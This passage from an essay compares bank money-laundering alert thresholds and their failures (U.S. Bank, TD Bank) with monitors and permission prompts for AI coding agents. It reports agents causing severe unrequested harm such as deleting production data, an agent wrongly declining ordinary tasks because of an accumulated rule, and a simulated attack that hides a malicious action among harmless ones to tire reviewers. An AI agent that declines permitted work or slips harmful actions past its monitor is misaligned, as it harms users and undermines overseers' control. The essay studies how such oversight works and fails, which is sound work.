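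Neither use finds anything that the original rules did not flag. The bank described in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* first runs its transactions through 70 to 100 fixed scenarios, and its model scores only the transactions that those scenarios flag.

The strongest academic study here, *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020), used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The researchers trained a model on about 28,000 transactions and tested it on nearly 5,000 later ones. Some had led to reports, some had triggered alerts that investigators cleared, and some were ordinary, uninvestigated transactions. The model outperformed the bank's existing system. It did worse when the researchers left cleared alerts out of the training data, as many earlier studies had, and leaving out ordinary transactions could also hurt performance.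 Without cleared alerts, the training data has no examples of payments that looked suspicious but didn't warrant a report, so the model can't learn to distinguish them from payments that did.

A later review, *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), summarises the DNB result as 51% fewer manual reviews with 80% of suspicious cases detected. Missing a fifth of the suspicious cases is a large loss in exchange for halving the work. Redhead found that regulators still seemed to expect banks to run old and new systems together so that no report would be lost. The test also can't show whether the model finds laundering that DNB's rules had missed, because all 147 reported transactions in the test set had first triggered an alert.

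The best live result comes from the Singapore bank OCBC, whose own staff wrote the study. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting money mules, people whose accounts move the proceeds of fraud. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. By my calculation, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, and false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

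That is a large improvement on both counts, and some of the model's labels come from police seizure orders instead of the bank's own judgement. But mule accounts are only one part of money laundering, and the number of mules may have changed between the two periods. The yield also doesn't measure how many mules the model missed.

Other reported gains vary too widely for an average to mean much. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) cites one system that cut alerts by 5.4% and another with false positives "below 3%", compared with over 95% for fixed rules. The second comparison is probably between a false positive rate and a false discovery rate, in which case it isn't evidence of improvement. Vendors and compliance staff told Redhead that reductions of 40% to 50% were possible. If 95% of a bank's alerts are false and it halves the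 number of false ones, about 90% of the remaining alerts will still be false.

A better ranking still needs a threshold, and OCBC's is worth testing. Its model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. The bank set the threshold at 0.8, the value with the best F1 score, a standard measure that balances false alerts against misses but doesn't account for the cost of either. Zhang and colleagues want a score of 0.8 to mean roughly an 80% chance that the customer is a mule. If it does, customers just below the threshold are also very likely to be mules, but the model raises no alert on them. If it doesn't, the scores are too high. Reviewing 50 customers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 would help show which is true, and would take about half a week of the analysts' time.

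## How budgets and sales pressure move the threshold

A bank can test its thresholds properly and still ignore the results because acting on them would cost money. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest in the United States, limited its alerts to roughly the number a small staff could review. It stopped testing its thresholds after the tests showed how much suspicious activity it was missing.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

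From 2004, U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial system called SearchSpace. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored how unusual each transaction was and ranked accounts by their total score every month. The system also ran 22 alert rules, which the bank called queries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the software vendor recommended that Security Blanket produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of every alert above a chosen score. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also capped the number of alerts from the six queries that produced the most.

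If a bank caps the number of alerts, its threshold rises as it grows. A bank with a million accounts and a cap of 500 alerts reviews the top 0.05% of accounts. If it doubles in size and keeps the same cap, it reviews only the top 0.025%, although nobody has decided to accept more risk.

Another rule made the queries ignore any account that had triggered an alert in the past 90 days, even if that alert had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a review of just three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 "productive" alerts. Staff also left many of the remaining alerts unread. A June 2013 review of wire transfers found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts, possibly counting some more than once, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

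The caps saved the bank money on wages. In 2012, it had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. Competitors were hiring them away because the bank paid below the market rate. One employee noted that the number of query alerts under review was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The officer added that a regulator could use the bank's below-threshold tests to argue that the bank should review more alerts.

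Those tests had begun in 2007. In November 2011, staff reported that over the past year an average of 50% of the transactions they sampled just below the caps had led to a SAR. (The U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%.) Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank did so because the tests exposed a problem it was failing to fix.

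The bank's regulator, the OCC, had warned several times against basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff, so bank officials avoided telling it about the caps. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors assured them that regulators knew about the caps and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013, employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the programme's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed those references. The OCC had also pressed for independent validation of the software since 2008. The manager who ran the software wrote the validations and asked a colleague to sign them, because an outside review would cost "tens of thousands".

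The bank began to fix the problem in June 2014 after questions from the OCC led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers. It then re-examined old transactions, in samples covering six months each, and filed 2,121 late SARs on more than $700 million of activity. Suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of these SARs. In February 2018, FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty and the OCC imposed a $75 million penalty, while the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to defer prosecution. These sums overlap because FinCEN counted $115 million of the forfeiture toward its penalty.

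FinCEN separately fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate.

### Why "most alerts are false" did not justify the caps

Half of the sampled cases just below U.S. Bank's query caps led to a report, even though most alerts overall were probably false. The re-examination produced 24,179 alerts, and about 91% of them led to no report.

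Both can be true because the false discovery rate is an average over all alerts, while the decision to raise a cap depends on the next cases the cap excludes. Suppose one rule produces 9,000 alerts a year, of which 2% lead to a report, and a capped rule produces 1,000, of which 55% do. Together they produce 730 reports from 10,000 alerts, so 93% of the alerts are false. But if half of the next 1,000 cases excluded by the cap are reportable, moving 1,000 reviews from the first rule to the second would add about 480 reports without extra staff.

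The table compares the cases that U.S. Bank's caps and other gaps had hidden. It assumes each review costs $50, as in the earlier cash-deposit example.

| Cases | Share that looked reportable | Review cost per case found |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the query caps (bank's own tests, 2011) | 50% | $100 |
| Just below the query caps (consultant, 68 accounts) | 38% | $131 |
| Just below the Security Blanket cap (consultant, 97 accounts) | 22% | $231 |
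| All alerts from the re-examination | 9% | $570 |
| Next 500 Security Blanket alerts a month, 2006 to 2008 | 3.4% | $1,470 |

The last row is calculated from the consultant's estimate that a monthly limit of 1,000 instead of 500 would have produced 561 more SARs over 33 months, with up to 16,500 extra reviews. If the bank would pay up to $2,000 to avoid missing a reportable case, as in the earlier example, every group in the table was worth reviewing.

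The consultant's samples are small. The consultant also counted any account without a reasonable explanation as "productive or potentially productive", which is a looser standard than the one for filing a SAR. But even the low end of the range for the 68 accounts, about 27%, is more than ten times the 2.5% at which a review would break even.

An agent monitor could have the same problem. Even if 98% of the actions it blocks are harmless, half of the actions it allows in some narrow category, such as uploads to unfamiliar servers, could be harmful. Its operator would need to test each category near the threshold to find out.

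### TD Bank and the transactions it did not monitor

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, budget pressure mainly affected which transactions the system checked at all. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). It left out most cheques and domestic transfers through the ACH network, which US banks use for wages and bills.

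Senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not rise from year to year even as profits and risks grew. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that two heads of the anti-money-laundering programme listed working within this limit as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. Between 2017 and 2021, staff proposed six new detection scenarios and the bank implemented none. Managers called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

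Gaps in coverage don't show up in the usual measures of a monitor's performance. Transactions the system never checks have a false positive rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. Suppose a bank's system catches 80% of the laundering in the 8% of volume it monitors. If laundering is spread evenly, the system catches about 6% of the total. The bank's false discovery rate and below-threshold tests would not reveal this, because both cover only monitored transactions.

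Some of the pressure at TD Bank did affect the thresholds and settings of existing rules. When staff proposed updates to the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would reduce false positives or leave them unchanged. Staff could therefore remove countries from the list but not add any. Adding every high-risk country would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250% for one group of rules, which covered cash machine withdrawals. Staff recommended updating the list and changing another setting to bring the number of alerts back down.

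The bank also monitored Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule required at least $10,000 in incoming transfers over five business days, but Zelle limited customers to $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender could trigger it only by using the full 30-day limit within those five days. The bank expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. In 2020, it dropped a plan to add Zelle to some terrorist-financing rules because they would have produced too many alerts. A replacement did not go live until February 2023.

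Even with so little coverage, reviewers had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the programme's global head responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

In 2011, managers also "paused" a rule for large cash deposits into business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. The rule would have raised more than 150 alerts about one group of customers who claimed to trade in precious metals. Together, three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.

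In 2023, managers learned from trials of new software how much the old system was missing. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the new alerts, but it began to address the gaps only after a regulator learned of them. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion in the criminal case. FinCEN imposed a separate penalty of $1.3 billion.

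Leaving most activity unreviewed can be reasonable when something else limits the harm it could do. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, about 93% of actions never reached the reviewer, almost the same as the share of payments that went unmonitored at TD Bank. But the sandbox limited what the Codex actions could do, while TD Bank had no comparable limit on those payments. Still, a vendor under pressure to interrupt users less could let more actions skip its classifier, and the classifier's published error rates might not change. Customers therefore need to know what share of actions the monitor checks and what damage the rest could do.

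### When someone else bears the harm

A bank pays its analysts' wages, but other people suffer most of the harm from the crimes that money laundering supports. Any firm that runs a monitor can likewise pay for the reviews while others suffer most of the harm from what the monitor misses.

The earlier threshold, F/(F + M), assumes that whoever sets it bears the full cost of both errors. Suppose instead that the firm bears all of the cost of a false block (F) but only a share s of the cost of a missed harmful action (M). In the formula, sM then replaces M, and the firm prefers to block when the probability of harm, p, is high enough:

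p > F / (F + sM)

With F at $2, M at $10,000 and s at 5%, the threshold is 2/502, or about 0.4%, which is about 20 times the 0.02% that would minimise the total cost. An action with a 0.3% chance of harm has an expected cost of $30, but the firm would allow it because its own share of that cost is only $1.50, less than the $2 cost of an interruption.

If the firm also bears only a share t of the cost of a false block, its threshold becomes tF/(tF + sM). The firm chooses the right threshold when t equals s, because the shares cancel out, but blocks too much when t is smaller than s. A bank that wrongly delays a customer's payment may be in this position, since the customer bears most of the cost.

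A penalty can make up for the share of harm that the firm doesn't bear. If a regulator finds a miss with probability q and charges a penalty P, the firm's expected cost of a miss is sM + qP. In the example, qP would have to be $9,500 to bring the threshold back to 0.02%. If regulators found 1 miss in 20, they would have to charge $190,000 for each miss they found.

U.S. Bank's forfeiture was about $249,000 per late SAR, though the figure per missed report is lower because the re-examination covered only part of the period. The caps seem to have been a poor financial decision even for the bank. At $500 each, a high estimate, reviewing the 24,179 alerts would have cost about $12 million. If the full five years had produced ten times as many alerts, the cost would have been about $120 million. At that cost, the caps made financial sense only if the chance of a penalty as large as the forfeiture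 was below about 23%, and the OCC had already warned the bank more than once.

The bet may have looked better to the managers who made it, because the savings appeared in their budgets every year, while the penalty came years later and fell mostly on shareholders. LaFontaine's fine was less than 0.1% of the forfeiture. Because a manager can bear much less of the harm than the firm does, penalizing the firm may not be enough to change the manager's decision.

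### Who pays when an agent monitor is wrong

A company that deploys an agent bears nearly all of the cost of false blocks because its own developers lose the time. Its share of the harm from misses depends on who is affected. The table keeps F at $2 and M at $10,000 and assumes a value of s for each of three kinds of harm.

| Harm from a missed action | Share the company bears | Threshold the company prefers |
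|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the company's own work | 100% | 0.02% |
| The agent leaks data about the company's customers | 20% | 0.1% |
| The agent damages a stranger's server | 1% | 2% |

A company has good reason to set a strict threshold for actions that could damage its own files and a loose one for actions that could harm strangers. Tuning the monitor on complaints from its own developers will probably lead to the same result, because strangers don't know about the threshold and so can't complain about it.

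The vendor's preferred threshold is less clear, because both errors affect the vendor mainly through its sales. Suppose a developer pays $2,400 a year, each false block adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that the developer cancels, and each missed $10,000 loss adds a 20% chance. A false block then costs the vendor $0.24 on average and a miss costs it $480, so the vendor prefers a threshold of 0.05%, two and a half times the 0.02% that suits the developer. If developers notice only half of the misses or blame half of them on something else, the vendor's preferred threshold rises to 0.1%.

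Publicity could reverse this result. If 1 miss in 1,000 becomes a scandal that costs the vendor $10 million in sales, the average miss costs it another $10,000. The vendor would then prefer a threshold of about 0.002%, nearly nine times stricter than the developer would want. These inputs are guesses, but the example shows that commercial pressure can lead a vendor to block too much as well as too little.

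The cost of a false block to the vendor also depends on how it charges customers. Under a fixed subscription, the vendor pays for the computing that each retry uses. If customers pay by usage, they pay for the retry, and the vendor loses money only if the false block leads them to use the product less.

### What is known about commercial pressure on agent monitors

Vendors have a clear commercial reason to reduce interruptions. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, since people who choose it may already have been heavier users or had work that suited long unattended runs. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work.

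The figure is also weak evidence about where to set the classifier's threshold, because it compares users of auto mode with everyone else, many of whom approve actions by hand. Halving the published false positive rate would prevent only one false block in every five sessions of 100 checked actions each, which is unlikely to affect output much. Commercial pressure is therefore probably stronger on decisions such as which mode to make the default and which actions skip the classifier than on the threshold.

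Anthropic stopped charging many Claude Code users for the classifier, so they no longer save money by switching it off, which should keep more of them protected. But Anthropic now pays for their checks, which gives it more reason to use a cheaper classifier or let more actions skip the check. If a check costs a tenth of a cent, a developer whose agent takes 100,000 checked actions a year costs Anthropic $100.

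No public evidence suggests that Anthropic has done either for this reason. Its documented changes mostly go the other way, including the hard denies and the stronger classifier that followed Apollo's tests. A default that interrupts people less can also help both sales and safety. Anthropic presents the new default as a safety improvement and reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

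There also seems to be no public case of a vendor loosening an agent monitor because customers complained. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a vendor has little reason to announce such a change and customers would struggle to notice a small one. Outsiders know about U.S. Bank's caps because the government obtained internal memos and published parts of them, and nobody has published comparable records from an agent vendor.

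The measures a company chooses can also show which errors it is under pressure to reduce. TD Bank's early tuning focused on cutting false positives and raising the share of alerts that led to a report, until a 2017 review recommended also focusing on "capturing true positives". Before launching Auto-review, OpenAI measured its usability mainly by how often it agreed with approvals that employees had already given, which also rewards a monitor for letting actions through. OpenAI's separate safety tests guard against that bias only if a poor result can delay a release or change a setting.

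### Pressure in the other direction

The strongest counter-pressure on banks comes from regulators who can limit their growth. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) bars TD Bank from raising its US assets above their September 2024 level until it fixes its programme. If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of failure. The bank also needs permission to open branches, and before it pays a dividend, its board must certify that the repairs have enough staff and money.

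Managers can weigh a fine against past savings, but these terms limit growth until the repairs are done, which affects the part of the business that executives care about most. TD Bank now calls the repairs its top priority. It spent $561 million on them in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). It is also cutting costs elsewhere and has beaten its company-wide savings target by almost 90%.

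Penalties on one bank don't reliably change the behaviour of others. In October 2026, the OCC fined American Express's US bank $350 million for failures that included inadequate resources. Over the past decade, the bank failed to properly identify and report about $13 billion in suspected trade-based money laundering, according to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). As at TD Bank, the weakness was largely in coverage. The bank's risk assessment had concentrated on deposit accounts, although cards were a much larger part of its business.

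Liability would affect agent vendors much as a penalty would. If customers or injured outsiders can recover their losses from the vendor, its share of M rises and it has reason to set a stricter threshold. If its contracts exclude such claims, its main reason to be strict is its reputation.

Published tests strengthen that pressure by making missed attacks visible to buyers. Anthropic, for example, commissioned and published the Trajectory Labs comparison with Codex. A vendor that expects to appear in such a comparison has a reason to catch more attacks. But unless the comparison also counts false blocks, the vendor can do well by blocking more actions.

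Large customers can push for stricter or looser monitoring. An employer bears more of the harm from a leak than the developer whose work the monitor interrupts, so it may want a stricter setting. Anthropic initially kept auto mode optional for enterprise customers so their administrators had time to review it. Administrators can turn it off for everyone or add their own hard denies. But employers also want more output. Garner Health, a health technology company, used the same central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

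A customer with enough bargaining power could also ask for the kind of information the U.S. Department of Justice sought from U.S. Bank. The department asked the court to make the bank meet FinCEN once a year for two years, explain why its resources were sufficient and identify the independent tests it had run. An agent vendor could similarly tell large customers how it tests for missed actions and notify them whenever it changes which actions the monitor checks.

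## How users and teams become more permissive

The checks on an agent can weaken without any decision by managers or vendors. A developer who is repeatedly asked to approve harmless actions starts to approve them faster, then writes allow rules to stop the prompts, and may finally turn the checks off. Each step saves time and usually does no harm, so the developer has little reason to reverse it.

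### From quick approval to no prompts

Anthropic published data in August 2026 showing that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, it had reported 93%. The refusal rate may therefore have more than halved, from 7% to 3%, although the two figures may cover different users or kinds of prompt.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true shares are probably higher.

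By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Depending on whether those are shares of users with rules or of all active users, either about half or nearly all of the users with rules had one that let the agent run almost anything.

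The growth doesn't prove that users were becoming less careful. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share of users with one can rise even if people write new rules at a steady or falling rate.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were moving towards bypassing the checks altogether.

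Running an agent without permission prompts can be reasonable inside a sandbox, and some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees used one for that reason. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in a sandbox. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported problems with agents and files (28%). That share is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, so it is weak evidence that automatic approval makes problems more likely.

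The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes as a sign that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. But The Decoder describes this increase as small, and an interruption may come too late if the action is irreversible.

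### What 1,053 testers missed

Anthropic also tested how well people review prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

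The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the rest of this table can be calculated from those figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If testers like these had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have caught only six of its 116 misses, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

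Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Either way, the decline accounts for few of the missed commands. If the testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 800.

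The study's main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk may read prompts more carefully, though months of harmless ones might make that developer less careful. Anthropic also ran the comparison while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

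Even if real developers were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch about 41% of the commands, less than half of what auto mode caught. This comparison covers only clearly dangerous commands. When a request is ambiguous, the user knows which files or branches they meant, while the classifier has to infer them, so a user who reads the prompt has an advantage that this study did not test.

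Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covered sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Severe harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

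Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review actions themselves when changing important production systems. Manual sessions may therefore have included more work that could cause severe harm.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because the longer runs contained more to flag. Severe harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode's rate the higher one. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is better evidence for that.

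### What research on other alarms has found

People in many jobs respond less to alarms after a run of false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few emergencies as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that the resulting false alarms can reduce operators' trust, so they respond more slowly or not at all.

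The best measurements come from hospitals and clinics. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care and about 326,000 drug warnings. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them, but accepted less than 1% of drug warnings.

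Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. But they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence that people respond less to numerous, repetitive alerts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they get used to an alert over time.

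Hospital staff sometimes turn off alarms, just as developers turn off prompts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Of these studies, 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. In some, staff had disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience with them had been exhausting.

Results from driving experiments are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable, while some earlier studies found that compliance barely changed with the rate of false alarms. The size of the cry-wolf effect in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its size in another.

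Security analysts also face attackers who hide a real attack in a flood of harmless alerts. Turan simulated this for agents, assuming that the reviewer tires after 25 cases. When 50 harmless actions preceded a malicious one, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the monitor sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never if it sent 26%.

### Whether approving 97% is rational

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 1 prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would refuse only 0.1% of prompts, while real users refuse 3%, or 30 times as many. The rate also doesn't show whether users read the prompts, because a user who refused 3% at random would have the same approval rate as one who read every prompt closely and refused 3%.

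Careful reading also takes time. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, each takes ten seconds to read, and the developer's time costs $60 an hour. Reading them all costs about $17 a day. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $10,000, the expected loss without reading is $100 a day, so reading is worthwhile if it catches more than about 17% of the harm. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, reading would cost slightly more than it saved.

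A sensible developer would skim most approval prompts and read closely when the possible damage is large. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A developer who did this would approve nearly everything but still stop a clearly dangerous command.

Most of the testers did not read the prompts. Their 13.6% refusal rate is only about 4.5 times the rate at which real users refuse ordinary prompts, and their 5% rate after 50 prompts is hardly higher than that of real users. But approving a dangerous command had no consequences for the testers, so it was rational for them not to read.

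Doctors have much more at stake, and reviewers can check their decisions against patients' records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of drug warnings. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study of warnings about drugs and kidney function, doctors overrode fewer warnings (78.2%), but only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate.

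There is good evidence that many overrides are rational. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 28 of 382 warnings were clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage.

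The kidney study points more towards habit. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the rest. The most frequent overriders were slightly less likely to make appropriate decisions. If they had simply learned which warnings to ignore, their decisions should have been better.

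Rarity therefore explains the high approval rate, but probably not all of the missed dangers. People who have good reason to skip most warnings also seem to skip some they should read.

### Fewer prompts and more careful decisions

Reducing the number of approval prompts saves time but may not make people more careful with those that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, including reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

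| How participants controlled the assistant | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and sent them the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In this study, people who were asked to approve each action blocked far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers blocked. The gap could be because bad requests were common, the prompts described each action in plain language, or the sessions were short.

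The participants who set standing rules did worst, although they saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. Having set rules, they may have assumed that the system was already protecting them. Yan added more people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

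People appear to look more closely at decisions that come less often and contain more information. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The two rates measure different things, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a better one. But to reject 39% of plans for good reasons, users must read many of them.

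A sandbox reduces approval prompts without requiring users to trust more commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. It contrasts sandboxing with "always allow" settings, which also reduce fatigue but quietly increase what the agent can do. A sandbox protects the user only if someone has configured it correctly.

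### How a team comes to accept the risk

Individual habits can become a team's standard practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA, where engineers had known for years about the problems that destroyed two space shuttles. Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster failed, and Columbia broke apart in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing.

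According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, though she had first expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage to its seals seemed more acceptable. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal.

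Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the engineers did not see the warnings as warnings. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest became routine, and people took their regularity as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected.

A team that uses coding agents can get the same signals from near misses. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder and a developer restores it from version control. If the next 50 runs go well, the team may treat the deletion as a fluke. If it happens every week, restoring folders may become routine. The team can come to accept an agent that regularly deletes the wrong files even if nobody breaks a rule.

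A clean record can also reassure a team more than it should. If a team lets its agent run database scripts without approval and 1,000 runs cause no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 harmful run in 333. If each harmful run loses $10,000, the expected loss could still be as high as $30 a run. The team would need about 15,000 harmless runs to show that the risk was below the 0.02% threshold in the earlier example.

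NASA's safety staff depended on the engineers for information, so they did not stop the drift. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, though nobody was concealing it. A company's security staff may be in the same position if allow rules sit in each developer's own settings file and developers report only the incidents that caused lasting damage.

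The comparison with NASA fits teams that carry on after near misses or ignore their own review rules better than it fits users who click through safe prompts. Approving a harmless command doesn't depart from any standard, so those users aren't normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense. In December 2025, Willison discussed an essay by Johann Rehberger that applied Vaughan's idea to AI, and asked whether anyone would act on the risk of prompt injection before an attack caused serious economic harm.

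### Rules that outlast their purpose

Teams also become stricter over time. After an agent does something wrong, someone adds a rule to prevent a repeat, and the rule often stays long after anyone needs it.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) documents 118 agent failures, nearly all within six weeks, in a personal collection of documents and scripts that three AI tools edited daily. The written rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then cut them by about a third, but they grew by 27% over the next three weeks. A larger study cited in the paper found that rule files in 1,867 code repositories more than tripled in length on average over their lifetimes, and that people were less likely to delete older instructions.

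Some of the rules caused false blocks. One guard searched each command for forbidden text and stopped a harmless document edit because the edit quoted a forbidden command. The same false block happened again weeks later. The guard could also miss the real command if the agent typed an extra option in the middle of it.

Another rule told the agent to question non-essential work when a deadline was close. In later tests on old copies of the files, the agent compared the files' deadlines with the current date, concluded that they were close, and declined the task in 7 of 30 runs.

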